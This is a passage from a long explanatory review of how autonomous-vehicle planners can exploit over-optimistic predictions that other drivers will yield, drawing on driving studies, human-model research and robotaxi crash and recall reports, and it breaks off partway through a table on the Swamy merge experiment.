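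They call this "exact conditioning", but by the definitions of Tang and colleagues it is an intervention. Exact conditioning would also have to weight each forecast by how likely SMART was to generate the planned movements itself. Tang and colleagues had noticed the same thing in earlier planners, whose designers wanted a conditional forecast but found that an exact one took too much computation. The designers imposed the car's movements instead, which gave them the kind of forecast a planner needs.

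A causal forecast can still mislead if the planner uses it for the wrong plan. To save computation, INTERACT forecasts responses to only five outline plans, then refines each plan without updating its forecast. A penalty keeps the refined plan close to the outline. When Distelzweig and colleagues removed the penalty, the car made more progress, but its score for keeping a safe time to collision fell by 6.3 points on one set of scenarios and 6.7 on another. The search had moved towards plans that exploited responses forecast for a different manoeuvre.

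Other planners use joint forecasts, which pair a future for the car with a future for the traffic. One forecast might pair "the car proceeds" with "cross traffic yields", and another "the car waits" with "cross traffic proceeds". *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (Wang, 2026) studies a planner that gives more weight to forecasts in which the car's path resembles the candidate plan. The planner multiplies each forecast's probability by exp(−d/τ), where d is the average distance between the two paths over six seconds and τ sets how sharply the weight falls as d grows.

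Suppose the two forecasts above start out equally likely, and a plan to proceed lies 1 m from the first path and 9 m from the second. The predicted chance that cross traffic yields rises from 50% to 88% with τ at 4 m, and to above 99.9% with τ at 1 m. The planner is conditioning on the whole path, so merely considering a plan to proceed raises the predicted chance of a yield. When Wang broke the learned pairing between the car's future and the traffic's, the planner changed its choice in 3.0% of cases at the wider setting and 8.1% at the narrower one. The recordings couldn't show which choices were better, partly because recorded traffic can't react to a different plan. In *Driving is a Game*, Distelzweig and colleagues describe joint approaches to prediction and planning as overconfident.

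Standard tests do little to expose this problem. Wang and colleagues note in their 2025 review that existing benchmarks typically evaluate forecasts made without the car's plan. Simulators used to test planners can contain the same leak. In some, an engineer can give one car a written instruction, such as to cut in late. Tung, Phoolari and colleagues found in *CaFe* (2026) that the instruction, or the plan it produces, can also influence the surrounding cars. Those cars may then slow before the cut-in is visible, which removes the conflict the engineer wanted to test.

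To measure the leak, Tung and colleagues ran each scene, then deleted the instructions and replayed the instructed cars' exact movements with the same random numbers. The other road users had the same movements to respond to in both runs, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from the instructions. In three existing designs, between 23% and 83% of nearby moving road users without instructions ended up more than half a metre from their positions in the first run. None did in a new simulator that Tung and colleagues built to prevent the leak. All four designs scored nearly the same on a standard realism benchmark, between 0.763 and 0.769. The leak did not always produce an early reaction. When Tung and colleagues let all the cars move freely in one leaking design, the responding car changed its movement before the instructed car did in only 2.6% of runs.

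Simulated drivers can still anticipate when the leak is prevented. In the new simulator, each car responds to forecasts of the other cars' movements, calculated only from what those cars have already done. Real drivers can likewise infer that a car is about to merge when it drifts towards the lane line. A version without the forecasts was equally free of leaks, but the responding car hit the instructed one in 9.8% of runs, compared with 5.8% when forecasts were included.

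### What the order of events cannot settle

Step-by-step forecasting corrects the error in the two-step merge because the recordings include the yield that came before the car moved. Suppose instead that a willing driver flashes their headlights before the merge. The merging driver sees the flash and goes, and then the driver behind falls back, but the recordings contain only positions and speeds. With the same proportions as before, 95% of recorded drivers yield after a car goes. A network that forecasts step by step will learn that figure, but only half of drivers will yield to an automated car that goes without waiting for a flash.

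The Shapley test would not detect this mistake, because the forecast uses no information from the future. The flash is a hidden common cause that explains both why the car went and why the other driver yielded. Tolstaya and colleagues give another example, in which two cars in parallel lanes slow down for the same traffic light. They acknowledge that their network can't determine whether one car is causing the other to slow.

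Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) state in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* that conditioning on an action gives the same answer as imposing it only if the recorded action reveals nothing about the world beyond the history the model already has. Human drivers notice indicators, gestures and where other people are looking, so their actions often reveal things that a record of positions and speeds leaves out. Recordings alone can't rule out unobserved causes, so Seff and colleagues claim only that respecting the order of events removes some false correlations.

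Careful driving also leaves few examples of the manoeuvres a planner most needs data on. In the 1,000 encounters above, the car went only 25 times when the driver behind had held speed. With the more careful drivers, it would do so five times. These cases are the only direct evidence of how drivers who hold speed respond when a car pushes in. Tang and colleagues therefore say that respecting the order of events is only a basic requirement. They recommend adding a detector for unfamiliar plans, so that the planner can't exploit forecasts where the model has little data.

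A simulator can supply the missing manoeuvres. In *BranchDrive*, Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon (2026) replayed 606 decision points in the CARLA driving simulator. At each one they ran the expert driver's choice and 12 alternatives: accelerating, braking, steering left and steering right, each at three strengths for 2.5 seconds. A model trained on the results ranked the options better than a fixed preference learned from the training data. But an added safety check, based on the predicted distance to other road users, had such a wide margin for error that it rejected every alternative to the expert's choice. The surrounding traffic was also simulated, so the dataset records how CARLA's cars respond to an abrupt manoeuvre, and people may respond differently.

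## What do planners wrongly assume about the people they model?

Even when a planner gets the order of events right, its human model has to rely on assumptions about what other drivers know, want or fear if a merge differs from everything on record. Common assumptions are that drivers know the car's plan, that a fitted reward function captures what they want, that they judge risks by expected reward, and that they will respond to the next version of the car as they did to the last. These assumptions simplify the calculation, but they can make an aggressive plan look safe.

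### That the driver knows the plan and makes way

Sadigh and colleagues' planner assumes that a human driver can see the autonomous car's whole plan and will choose the best response to it. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues object in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) that this makes the driver a pure follower who can only accommodate the plan. When the car tries to merge, a real driver might speed up to close the gap so that the car gives up. The planner can't predict this because, in its model, nothing the driver does can change the car's plan.

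This follower assumption makes an early move look easy to accommodate. Suppose a merge works only if the driver behind falls back by 4 m within two seconds. A driver who knows this from the start can do it by braking at 2 m/s². A driver who notices after one second has to brake at 8 m/s², about as hard as most cars can brake on a dry road. The planner scores the merge using the 2 m/s² figure.

Fisac and colleagues tested the assumption on a simulated two-lane highway, where the automated car's reward favoured driving slightly faster than the other car and being ahead of it. In one test, the car came up behind a simulated driver who held a steady 24 m/s. The planner looked two seconds ahead and tried several starting manoeuvres, which made it too slow to run in real time, but the car still braked abruptly to avoid a collision and stayed behind. Replanning didn't help because, at every step,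 the planner wrongly predicted that the driver would accelerate as hard as possible for the next second.

The correction splits planning into two levels. The upper level treats the next five seconds as a game between the two cars, in half-second steps, with a simplified description of how they move. It works backwards from the last step. For each situation and each possible action by the car, it uses the noisily rational model to calculate how likely each response from the driver is and how well the car then does on average. The driver in this game knows only the current situation and the car's current action, and can choose differently at the next step, so the car still leads, but only for half a second at a time.

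The lower level plans the next half-second of steering and acceleration in full detail. It scores each plan as

reward over the next 0.5 s + V(state at the end)

where V is the upper level's estimate of how well the car can do from there.

With both levels of the planner, the car overtook the driver ahead and completed a difficult merge, in which it started behind the other car in the next lane and had to pass it before moving over. With the lower level alone, it managed neither. One version of the two-level planner drove up behind the other car to press the driver to change lanes, and another reached 39.94 m/s, nearly 5 m/s above its target speed. Fisac and colleagues point out that how aggressive the car is depends on the reward its designers choose.

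They had left the influence term in Sadigh's method out of the lower level. This term estimates how a change in the car's plan will shift the driver's response. When they put it back, the car in the difficult merge moved over before it had passed the other car, and the two collided. Only this term had changed, so the result is good evidence that the follower assumption can cause a crash. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, because it comes from a few runs with a simulated driver, and in some other situations the term made no difference.

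Trautman and Patel raise a similar objection about robots in crowds. In *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, they argue against forecasting how a crowd will react to a given robot path. In such a forecast, everyone gives way, so it "implicitly assumes that the robot has the ability to control the crowd". If the model predicts that people will move aside for any path, the best path is always the straight line to the goal. Forecasting step by step doesn't solve this if the model still makes that prediction.

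Trautman (2017), in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, instead treats crossing a crowd as a decision that the robot and the people make together. The method makes a separate forecast for each of them, including the robot, and multiplies the forecasts by a factor ψ that is close to zero for paths that collide:

p(robot's path, person's path) ∝ ψ(robot's path, person's path) · p(robot's path) · p(person's path)

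The robot finds the most probable pair of paths and takes the first step of its own path. The spread of each forecast represents how willing that party is to compromise.

Relying on people to make room only works if the model's estimate of their flexibility is correct. Suppose a robot and a pedestrian are heading straight for each other and need 1 m of sideways distance to pass. If the model's forecasts for the two have the same spread, each moves 0.5 m in the most probable pair of paths. If the model gives the pedestrian twice the robot's spread, the robot moves 0.2 m and leaves the other 0.8 m to the pedestrian. If the pedestrian then moves only 0.5 m, they will be 0.3 m short of the distance they need to pass. Trautman and Patel acknowledge that misjudging flexibility makes a robot either too aggressive or too cautious.

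They also reproduce results from trials in real crowds. A planner with a joint model was unsafe in 19% of 108 runs, while a planner that ignored cooperation was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs. These figures support modelling cooperation, but they don't show how dangerous it is to assume that everyone will give way, because neither planner assumed that.

### That a fitted reward captures what the driver wants

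A driver model whose reward function is fitted to real driving should drive roughly as people do. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) tested this in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, using a driver model copied from Sadigh's planner with all the original reward features except heading.

Siebinga and colleagues used drone recordings of German motorways and fitted a separate set of reward weights to each of 5,581 lane changes to the left. The fitting failed for 2,302 of these, apparently because the procedure moved toward weights that rewarded drivers for departing from their preferred speed. For the other 3,279, they placed the fitted model in the driver's original situation and had it choose the actions with the highest reward. They even gave it the exact future paths of the surrounding cars.

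| What the model did where the real driver had changed lanes | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Changed lanes | 40.2% |
| Collided | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the car in front | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

When the model did change lanes, it left much less time before a possible collision than people do. Siebinga and colleagues measured this by inverse time to collision, the speed at which a car is closing on the one ahead divided by the gap between them. At the moment of the lane change, the mean was 0.19 per second for the human drivers and 0.47 for the model. At constant speeds, those values correspond to collisions about 5.3 and 2.1 seconds away.

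The bell-shaped collision penalty around other cars causes the problem because it depends only on distance. Pulling out near a car moving at the same speed may be quite safe, but it still gets a high penalty. Many of the recorded drivers pulled out this way, and nothing else in the reward function explains why, so the only way to fit their behaviour is to give the collision penalty a low weight.

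A simplified example shows how the model can learn the low collision weight that then causes crashes. The model plans only a fifth of a second ahead, so suppose changing lanes raises the collision feature by 0.5 and brings no benefit within that time. The only alternative is to stay in lane. The noisily rational model gives the lane change a probability of 12% with a collision weight of 4 and 45% with a weight of 0.4, so the recorded lane change favours the lower weight.

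Once fitted, however, the model always picks the action with the highest reward. It never changes lanes in this example because doing so lowers its reward at either weight, so it closes in on the slower car ahead. The low weight gives it little reason to brake, and it hits that car. Siebinga and colleagues would have expected the same flawed features with hand-picked weights to cause mistimed lane changes, but fitting the weights to real drivers led to collisions instead.

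They doubt that more data would help much, because the problem is in the features. They suggest replacing the distance penalty with one based on time to collision. The very short planning horizon may also explain some of the failures.

A planner that used this model would make two kinds of mistake. When the model wrongly predicts that other drivers will close gaps recklessly, the car holds back unnecessarily. The more dangerous mistake is predicting that a driver will stay in lane when the driver is about to pull out, because accelerating past then looks safe. Siebinga and colleagues didn't connect the model to a planner, so they couldn't measure how often each mistake would occur, but a planner's search would favour plans that rely on the second.

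### That people judge risks by their expected reward

When a driver has two options, the noisily rational model never gives the worse one a probability above 50%, so it can't describe situations where most people choose the worse option. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) looked for such situations in choices that involve risk.

In one driving example, an automated car is waiting to turn left while an oncoming driver approaches a yellow light. If stopping has the higher expected reward for that driver, the noisily rational model predicts that the driver will stop, so the turn looks safe. But some drivers will gamble on making the light, and the car will turn into their path.

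Kwon and colleagues propose a human model based on cumulative prospect theory, from behavioural economics, which transforms rewards and probabilities before combining them:

v(R) = R^a for gains, and −λ(−R)^b for losses

w(p) = p^g / ( p^g + (1 − p)^g )^(1/g)

When the exponents a and b are below 1, the difference between two large amounts counts for less than the same difference between two small ones. When λ is above 1, losses count for more than gains. When g, which has a separate version for losses, is below 1, small probabilities count for more than their actual size. The transformed value replaces the expected reward in the noisily rational formula.

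In an online survey, 30 people imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Running a red light would cost them $500, but stopping would make them late, and they would be fined for that too. When the light had a 95% chance of turning red, stopping was the better choice, and most people stopped. When the chance was 5%, accelerating was better on average, but most people still stopped. The prospect-theory model matched the answers much better than the noisily rational model in the 5% case, and the two models did about equally well in the 95% case.

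These people were more cautious than the noisily rational model predicts, so the error would make an automated car wait unnecessarily. Kwon and colleagues used only simulated drivers to study the dangerous case, where drivers accelerate towards a light that will probably turn red. The prospect-theory model could fit this behaviour, but that is weak evidence because the model has several extra parameters and can fit many patterns. Kwon and colleagues warn that it could overfit when data are scarce. People also chose the better option in 93% of trials when one was clearly better, so the noisily rational model mainly fails on close calls, which may well include contested merges.

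A second experiment tested what happens when a robot acts on the assumption. Ten people worked with a robot arm to stack cups into one of two towers. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain, while an unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21. Under the noisily rational model, people are therefore more likely to choose the unstable tower. But if they value points by their square root (a = 0.5, with probabilities unchanged), the stable tower is worth 4.5 and the unstable one 2.0.

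Participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the robot arm planned with the noisily rational model, it often reached for a cup that the person wanted, then had to replan. With the prospect-theory model, people finished significantly sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance.

### That drivers will respond as they did before

Engineers usually fit a human model once and then use it to plan for a car whose behaviour may change. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) analysed how 50 licensed drivers in a virtual-reality simulator responded to automated cars at a four-way junction. One car always yielded, one never yielded, and one adapted to the driver, using a network trained on encounters between people. Each car matched the driver's speed on the approach, so both reached the junction at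 about the same time.

In a scenario with no clear right of way, the driver crossed first in 36 of 49 trials with the car that always yielded, 30 of 50 with the one that adapted, and 3 of 50 with the one that never yielded. The cars' programming partly explains these differences. To describe the drivers' own behaviour, Broaddus and colleagues fitted a response map for each car and scenario, a linear formula that predicts the driver's acceleration from three seconds of both cars' positions, with a half-second delay for reaction time.

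The maps differed between cars, even among trials in which the automated car crossed first. When the right of way was unclear, drivers accelerated earlier for the car that always yielded and held back for the other two. In another scenario, they braked when the yielding or adapting car came close, but accelerated when the car that never yielded came close, because it would soon be out of the way.

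Suppose engineers fit a model of human drivers to traffic around a self-driving car that never yields. The model will predict that drivers hold back. If the engineers then release a version of the car that yields more often, drivers may come to expect this and start setting off early. The old model would still predict that they wait, so the car's planner would underestimate the risk of going first.

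Broaddus and colleagues didn't test this directly, since they never used a map fitted to one car to predict responses to another. Drivers may also follow one complicated rule that looks different when researchers fit a linear formula to different sets of situations, so different maps don't prove that drivers changed how they make decisions. Either way, a simple model fitted around one car can be wrong around the next. Drivers went ahead of the never-yielding car so rarely that Broaddus and colleagues had to exclude those trials, which leaves a gap in the data where a planner would most need them.

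### What happened when trained agents met real people

Researchers can use a cooking game to compare assumptions about people without putting anyone at risk. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then dish it up and deliver it for 20 points. To score well, they have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way.

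Carroll and colleagues chose a cooperative game because wrong assumptions about people do more harm there. An agent that prepares for a perfect opponent in a purely competitive game can only benefit from the opponent's mistakes, whereas an agent in a cooperative game suffers from its partner's mistakes. In their example, an agent picks an option that earns 8 points if its partner plays perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1 point, the worst possible result. Merging is cooperative in this respect, since neither driver benefits from a crash.

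"On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" compares agents trained to play a cooperative cooking game. Some learned by playing with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents, so they performed best with partners who played as they did. Others trained with a human model that imitated recordings of people playing together. Sixty people each played with one type of agent in five kitchens. The agents trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The overall difference was significant (F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < 0.01), though smaller than in simulation.

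In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents trained without human data usually expected everyone to move in the same direction for a given part of the task. They often collided with people coming the other way, and kept colliding until the person yielded. By yielding, people in effect made the follower assumption true. People also learned the agents' habits and kept clear of them. Carroll and colleagues suspect this raised the scores of the agents with the worst assumptions.

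Carroll and colleagues also tested planners, though only with simulated people in two kitchens. One planner computed the best joint plan for both cooks and replanned after every move. It did well with a copy of itself but much worse with a simulated person, partly because its plan relied on its partner moving optimally, and human play is much slower. A planner that had the exact model of its partner did better. But a planner with a model fitted to different recordings of the same game got stuck in loops, even though its model and the simulated partner both imitated human players. To keep the computation manageable, Carroll and colleagues had removed the randomness from these models, which may have made the planner more sensitive to small errors.

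It isn't clear why training with the human model helped. The model behaved more randomly than agents trained by self-play, so agents trained with it may simply have learned to handle a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation unlikely, but *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, 2021) made it more plausible. Strouse trained agents with a varied set of artificial partners, including versions of each partner saved partway through its training. When paired with real people, these agents scored significantly higher than agents trained with an imitation of human play.

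Varied training partners can still share a goal that people don't have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. An agent trained by Strouse's method ignored what the player was doing and added onions, which made the soup worthless. The agent's training partners had differed in skill and habits, but they had all learned to pursue the game's score.

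## Have cars crashed because an expected yield did not come?

At least one has. On 14 February 2016, a self-driving Lexus that Google was testing in Mountain View, California, drove into the side of a passing bus after its software predicted that the bus would yield. Companies have since reported other crashes that followed wrong predictions, but none of the predictions they disclosed was of a yield. It is hard to tell from public records whether a planner's search favoured the error or the software just made a bad forecast.

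### The bus on El Camino Real

The fullest account of the crash is in Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), a monthly update from when Waymo was still Google's self-driving project. The road, El Camino Real, has three lanes in each direction, and the right-hand lane is often wide enough for two lines of traffic. A car that waits in the middle of this lane to turn right blocks everyone behind it. A few weeks before the crash, engineers had begun to enable the car to keep close to the kerb before a right turn, as human drivers do, so that others could pass on its left.

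SiliconANGLE's *It had to happen eventually* (2016) quotes the accident report Google filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. According to the report, the car had signalled to turn right on red into Castro Street and had pulled towards the kerb. It detected sandbags around a storm drain in its path, so it stopped and let other vehicles pass. It then began to steer back towards the middle of the lane. Its left front fender hit the right side of the bus, DW reported.

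Google reported in its filing that the car was moving at under 2 mph and the bus at about 15 mph, according to a Reuters story in the Lincoln Daily News. The car and its test driver "believed the bus would slow", but the vehicles collided three seconds later. At those speeds, the car would move less than 3 m in three seconds and the bus about 20 m, so even a bus driver willing to yield would have had little movement to notice and little time to react.

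The car had detected the bus. Waymo explains that the software predicted the bus would yield because the car was ahead of it. The test driver was watching the bus in the mirror and also expected it to slow or stop. Google imagined that the bus driver had assumed the car would stay put. Google accepted some responsibility because the collision would not have happened if its car hadn't moved. The local transit authority said the bus driver was not at fault, according to Vision Systems Design's *Google self-driving car collides with bus in minor accident*.

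Google's engineers replayed the crash and thousands of variations in a simulator. They then changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield than other vehicles. This suggests the model of human drivers had been too optimistic about buses in general, not just about one unusual manoeuvre. The test driver made the same mistake without an algorithm searching through candidate plans, so the search isn't needed to explain the crash.

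The search may still have contributed by favouring a move with an over-optimistic forecast, but Google did not disclose which options the car compared or how it scored them. It also did not explain whether the software predicted a separate response to each possible move or followed a general rule that vehicles behind give way to those ahead.

### A left turn in June 2022

On 3 June 2022, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was turning left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. An oncoming car was travelling at about 40 mph in a lane for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, states that Cruise's software predicted the oncoming car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. An emergency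 feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a front-end collision. The oncoming car then left the turning lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise car's right rear side.

The software predicted that the other car would get in the way, so it was not counting on a yield. The Cruise car stopped partly to "create a path for the other vehicle", according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), a fuller version of the filing. Cruise told NHTSA that the prediction was reasonable because the other car was in the right-turn lane. Neither filing mentions the Cruise car influencing the other driver, either in the software's forecast or on the road. The driver may have swerved to get around a car that had stopped in the intersection, but Cruise gives no reason for the change of direction. Cruise entered "NR", for "not reported", in the field for the cause of the defect.

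Police found the other driver most at fault, for speeding in a lane meant for turning. Cruise suspended left turns of this kind and reduced the area where its cars operated, then released new software on 6 July. Cruise determined that the new software would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision. In late August, after NHTSA suggested a recall as the right way to inform the public, Cruise filed one covering 80 vehicles, all of which already had the update. The company had counted one such crash in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic.

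### Robotaxi crashes in 2025 and 2026

A crash in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025 was close to the reverse of Google's, because the software failed to predict a yield that did come. An unoccupied robotaxi from Zoox, which Amazon owns, was approaching a car that was creeping out of a driveway. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox blames an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the robotaxi's lane, a fault it found only at speeds above 40 mph. The robotaxi slowed and steered right. But the other car stopped, "fully yielding" to the robotaxi, according to Zoox's account in Claims Journal's *Amazon's Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Software Recall After Self-Driving Crash* (2025), and the robotaxi couldn't brake in time.

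Wrong predictions can also make a car too cautious. In April 2024, a Zoox test car's software wrongly predicted a collision with a motorcycle weaving through traffic. The car braked unnecessarily hard, and the motorcycle hit it from behind.

Among recent crashes, those involving Avride's cars look most like cases where an expected yield did not come. The cars carry Uber passengers in Dallas with a human operator in the driver's seat. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2026, and its *ODI Resume* (2026) lists 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, with one alleged minor injury. Avride says NHTSA cited 21 incidents. Videos showed some of the cars changing lanes into the path of nearby vehicles or directly into them. Others failed to slow for vehicles ahead or hit stationary objects. NHTSA thought the crashes might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness" as well as insufficient competence.

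Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) acknowledges that its software could move a car into the next lane without properly yielding to a vehicle there. The report attributes this to software that could carry out "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence", but doesn't specify what the software was confident about. The software may have predicted that the other driver would make room, or it may have misjudged the gap. Part of the remedy was to block lane changes when the software identifies a potential conflict, which suggests that the older software sometimes identified a conflict and changed lanes anyway. It could have done so because it expected the other driver to yield or because its safety margin was too small.

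The reports on individual crashes don't settle whether cars have crashed because an expected yield did not come. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces one from December 2025, in which an Avride car travelling at 7 mph began to move right while a heavy truck in the lane to its right "proceeded straight". The front right of the car hit the rear left of the truck. In another report on the Platform Aeronaut site, an Avride car signalled, pulled out to pass a stationary work truck and hit a pickup that was driving straight in the next lane. This situation resembles Google's, but the description doesn't mention whether the software predicted that the pickup would slow.

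Several other recent cases involve different faults. Waymo recalled cars in 2026 for entering freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*) and for failing to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). NHTSA is examining whether Waymo cars still pass stopped school buses (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*).

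Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) describes cars that crossed lane lines near intersections and sometimes stopped in front of oncoming traffic, where avoiding a crash could depend on an oncoming driver noticing and reacting. Zoox found 62 unnecessary crossings and no collisions. Zoox traced the crossings to several causes, such as mislabelled double-parked vehicles and unexpected route changes, but did not mention expected yields.

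Waymo has made its cars less deferential. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, who says the company has been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He calls this necessary for expanding in San Francisco, because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. In an interview for NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley said that a Waymo used to always let the other driver go first when both reached a four-way stop together. Now a Waymo that arrives first is more likely to go.

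A car that goes first more often also relies more often on other people to yield, and some of them may still expect Waymos to wait. A pedestrian told Bindley he was "taken off guard" when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had cleared its front. His account doesn't show that the change has caused crashes. Waymo reports 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers have, though that figure doesn't isolate the effect of the more assertive software. Ludwick didn't say whether engineers had changed the human model, the reward or something else.

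### How to tell exploitation from an ordinary error

Investigators could start by replacing the predicted response with the real one and scoring the car's options again. If the same plan still scores best, the error didn't decide the choice. If another plan scores best, the error changed the choice, but that alone doesn't show that the search contributed.

In March 2023, a Cruise car crashed into a bus with two jointed sections that had pulled out in front of it. The bus's rear section hid the front one from view. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains that the software wrongly inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and would take the rear section with it. The bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late. With a correct forecast, the car would presumably have braked earlier, so the error affected its choice. But the mistake was about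 how the bus was already moving, not how it would respond to a particular plan, and a car that considered very few plans could have made it too.

Investigators would need a log of the alternative plans and the response the model predicted for each to attribute a crash to the planner's search. Suppose a car behind an obstacle can wait, pull out slowly or pull out quickly while a bus approaches. Waiting scores 0. Pulling out scores 5 if the bus yields and −100 if it doesn't, so the planner will pull out only if the predicted chance of a yield is above about 95%. The bus actually has an 80% chance of yielding, whether the car pulls out slowly or quickly.

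| Option | Predicted chance of a yield | Predicted score | Score at the true chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | – | 0 | 0 |
| Pull out slowly | 90% | −5.5 | −16 |
| Pull out quickly | 98% | 2.9 | −16 |

The model is too optimistic about both manoeuvres, and the planner chooses the one with the larger error. If pulling out quickly had not been an option, the car would have waited, which is clear evidence that the search exploited the model. If the log had shown 98% for both manoeuvres, a planner that considered only one way of pulling out would have made the same mistake. The model's error would still have determined the choice, but comparing more manoeuvres would not have caused the mistake.

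The log should also include a forecast for the case where the car waits. If the predicted chance that the bus slows is 10% when the car waits and 98% when it pulls out, the plan relied on the car's move to make the bus slow. If the chance is 98% either way, the planner predicted that the bus would slow anyway.

The last column is the hardest to fill in because a crash shows how one driver responded to one manoeuvre, not how often drivers would yield to it or to the alternatives. Engineers can replay the scene in a simulator, as Google did, but the simulated bus driver is another model of human behaviour and may be wrong in the same way.

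Engineers could search a whole fleet's records for every case in which the model gave the chosen manoeuvre a 98% chance of a yield, then count how many drivers yielded. If only 80% did, the forecasts were too optimistic, but the planner's preference for high-scoring manoeuvres may not be the reason. To find out, engineers would also need to check the model's 98% forecasts for manoeuvres that the planner had not picked for their high scores. Recordings of human drivers are a poor comparison, because people often wait for a yield before they go. It would be fairer to have the same cars sometimes choose at random among manoeuvres that are safe even if nobody yields.

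### Why crash reports rarely contain the evidence

NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in 2021, requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. The Avride report that Platform Aeronaut reproduces gives the car's speed, the weather, both vehicles' movements and the damage. It doesn't include the car's predictions or alternative plans, and the public version omits even the exact date and street.

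Recall reports describe a defect and its remedy, which a company can do without disclosing how its planner scored possible actions. Cruise entered "NR" for the cause in its reports on the 2022 and 2023 crashes. It came closest to listing alternatives when it stated that the car had chosen between "two different risk scenarios" in 2022, but it did not describe the predicted outcome of either in any detail.

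NHTSA can ask companies for more information than it publishes. Avride reviewed near misses and disengagements of its automated system, then sent the agency a response and supporting information in August 2026. But companies can ask NHTSA to keep their answers private. In June 2025, Tesla told the agency that its answers about robotaxi safety were confidential business information, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Contacts Tesla on Robotaxi Issues Seen in Online Videos* (2025). Companies have a commercial reason to withhold a log of candidate plans and scores, because it would reveal much about how their planners work.

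Crash reports also leave out near misses, where another driver braked hard and prevented a crash after a wrong prediction. Most evidence of these is in the companies' own logs.

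## Would a more accurate human model solve the problem?

Companies could use their logs to build better human models, and a perfect model would end model exploitation. If it predicted the outcome of every plan correctly, the plan with the highest predicted score would be the best one. A nearly perfect model would at least limit the damage. Suppose the predicted score of every plan is within ε of its true score. As before, c is the plan with the highest prediction, b is the truly best plan, v stands for true scores and ṽ for predicted ones. Then

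v_c ≥ ṽ_c − ε ≥ ṽ_b − ε ≥ v_b − 2ε

The first and last steps follow from the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because the planner ranked c above b. So the chosen plan is at most 2ε worse than the best one, however extensively the planner searches.

But ε is the largest error on any plan the search might reach, and it can stay the same while the average error on recorded driving falls. More accuracy helps only if it reduces the error on the plans the search might reach.

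Even perfect forecasts don't guarantee good driving. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) paired two planners with several forecasting models in 50 simulated scenes where the car had to interact with another road user. The surrounding traffic replayed recordings whatever the car did, so the team could also give both planners an exact forecast. Given the same exact forecast, a planner that considers one future per road user still collided in 12% of scenes, while one that plans separate continuations for different futures collided in 2%.

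Among the learned models, greater accuracy brought no clear benefit. Shrinking one network from 65.2 million parameters to 9.3 million made its forecasts slightly worse, but the more cautious planner's collision rate fell from 8% to 2%. That is a drop from four scenes with collisions to one, too few to show that the smaller network is better. Accuracy did matter up to a point, since the same planner got its lowest overall score with crude forecasts that ignored the road and the other traffic. These results don't show whether a model can predict how other traffic responds to the car, because the traffic was replayed and couldn't respond.

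### The merge that was missing from the data

Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), designed a merge that depends on such a response. A robot car starts in the middle lane of a simulated three-lane road. Two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, and a human car follows in the middle or left lane. The robot car earns the most reward by moving into the left lane ahead of the person, who has to make room. If it waits for the person to pass, it makes less progress.

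The person was also a program, which planned five steps ahead at every step and chose the actions with the highest total reward. The reward depended on distance from the robot car, distance from lane edges, forward progress, gentle control and staying on the road. The program had access to the robot car's plan, so the follower assumption was true in this simulation. Swamy and colleagues could therefore start with a human model whose assumptions were exactly right and then make them wrong in controlled ways.

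That model was reward-based, like Sadigh's, with the same features as the simulated person, and only the weights had to come from data. Its rival was a neural network with three layers of 128 units. The network took in both cars' recent movements, the current state and the robot car's plan, and returned a prediction of the person's actions. Both models began with recordings of the person driving alone, which contain no reactions to anyone. Swamy and colleagues then gave the network one of three kinds of further data:

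| Further training data | How the robot car drove | What the planner did with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Drives collected beforehand | At constant speed near the person | Did not learn to merge ahead |
| The planner's own drives | According to the latest network, which they then retrained | Did not learn to merge ahead |
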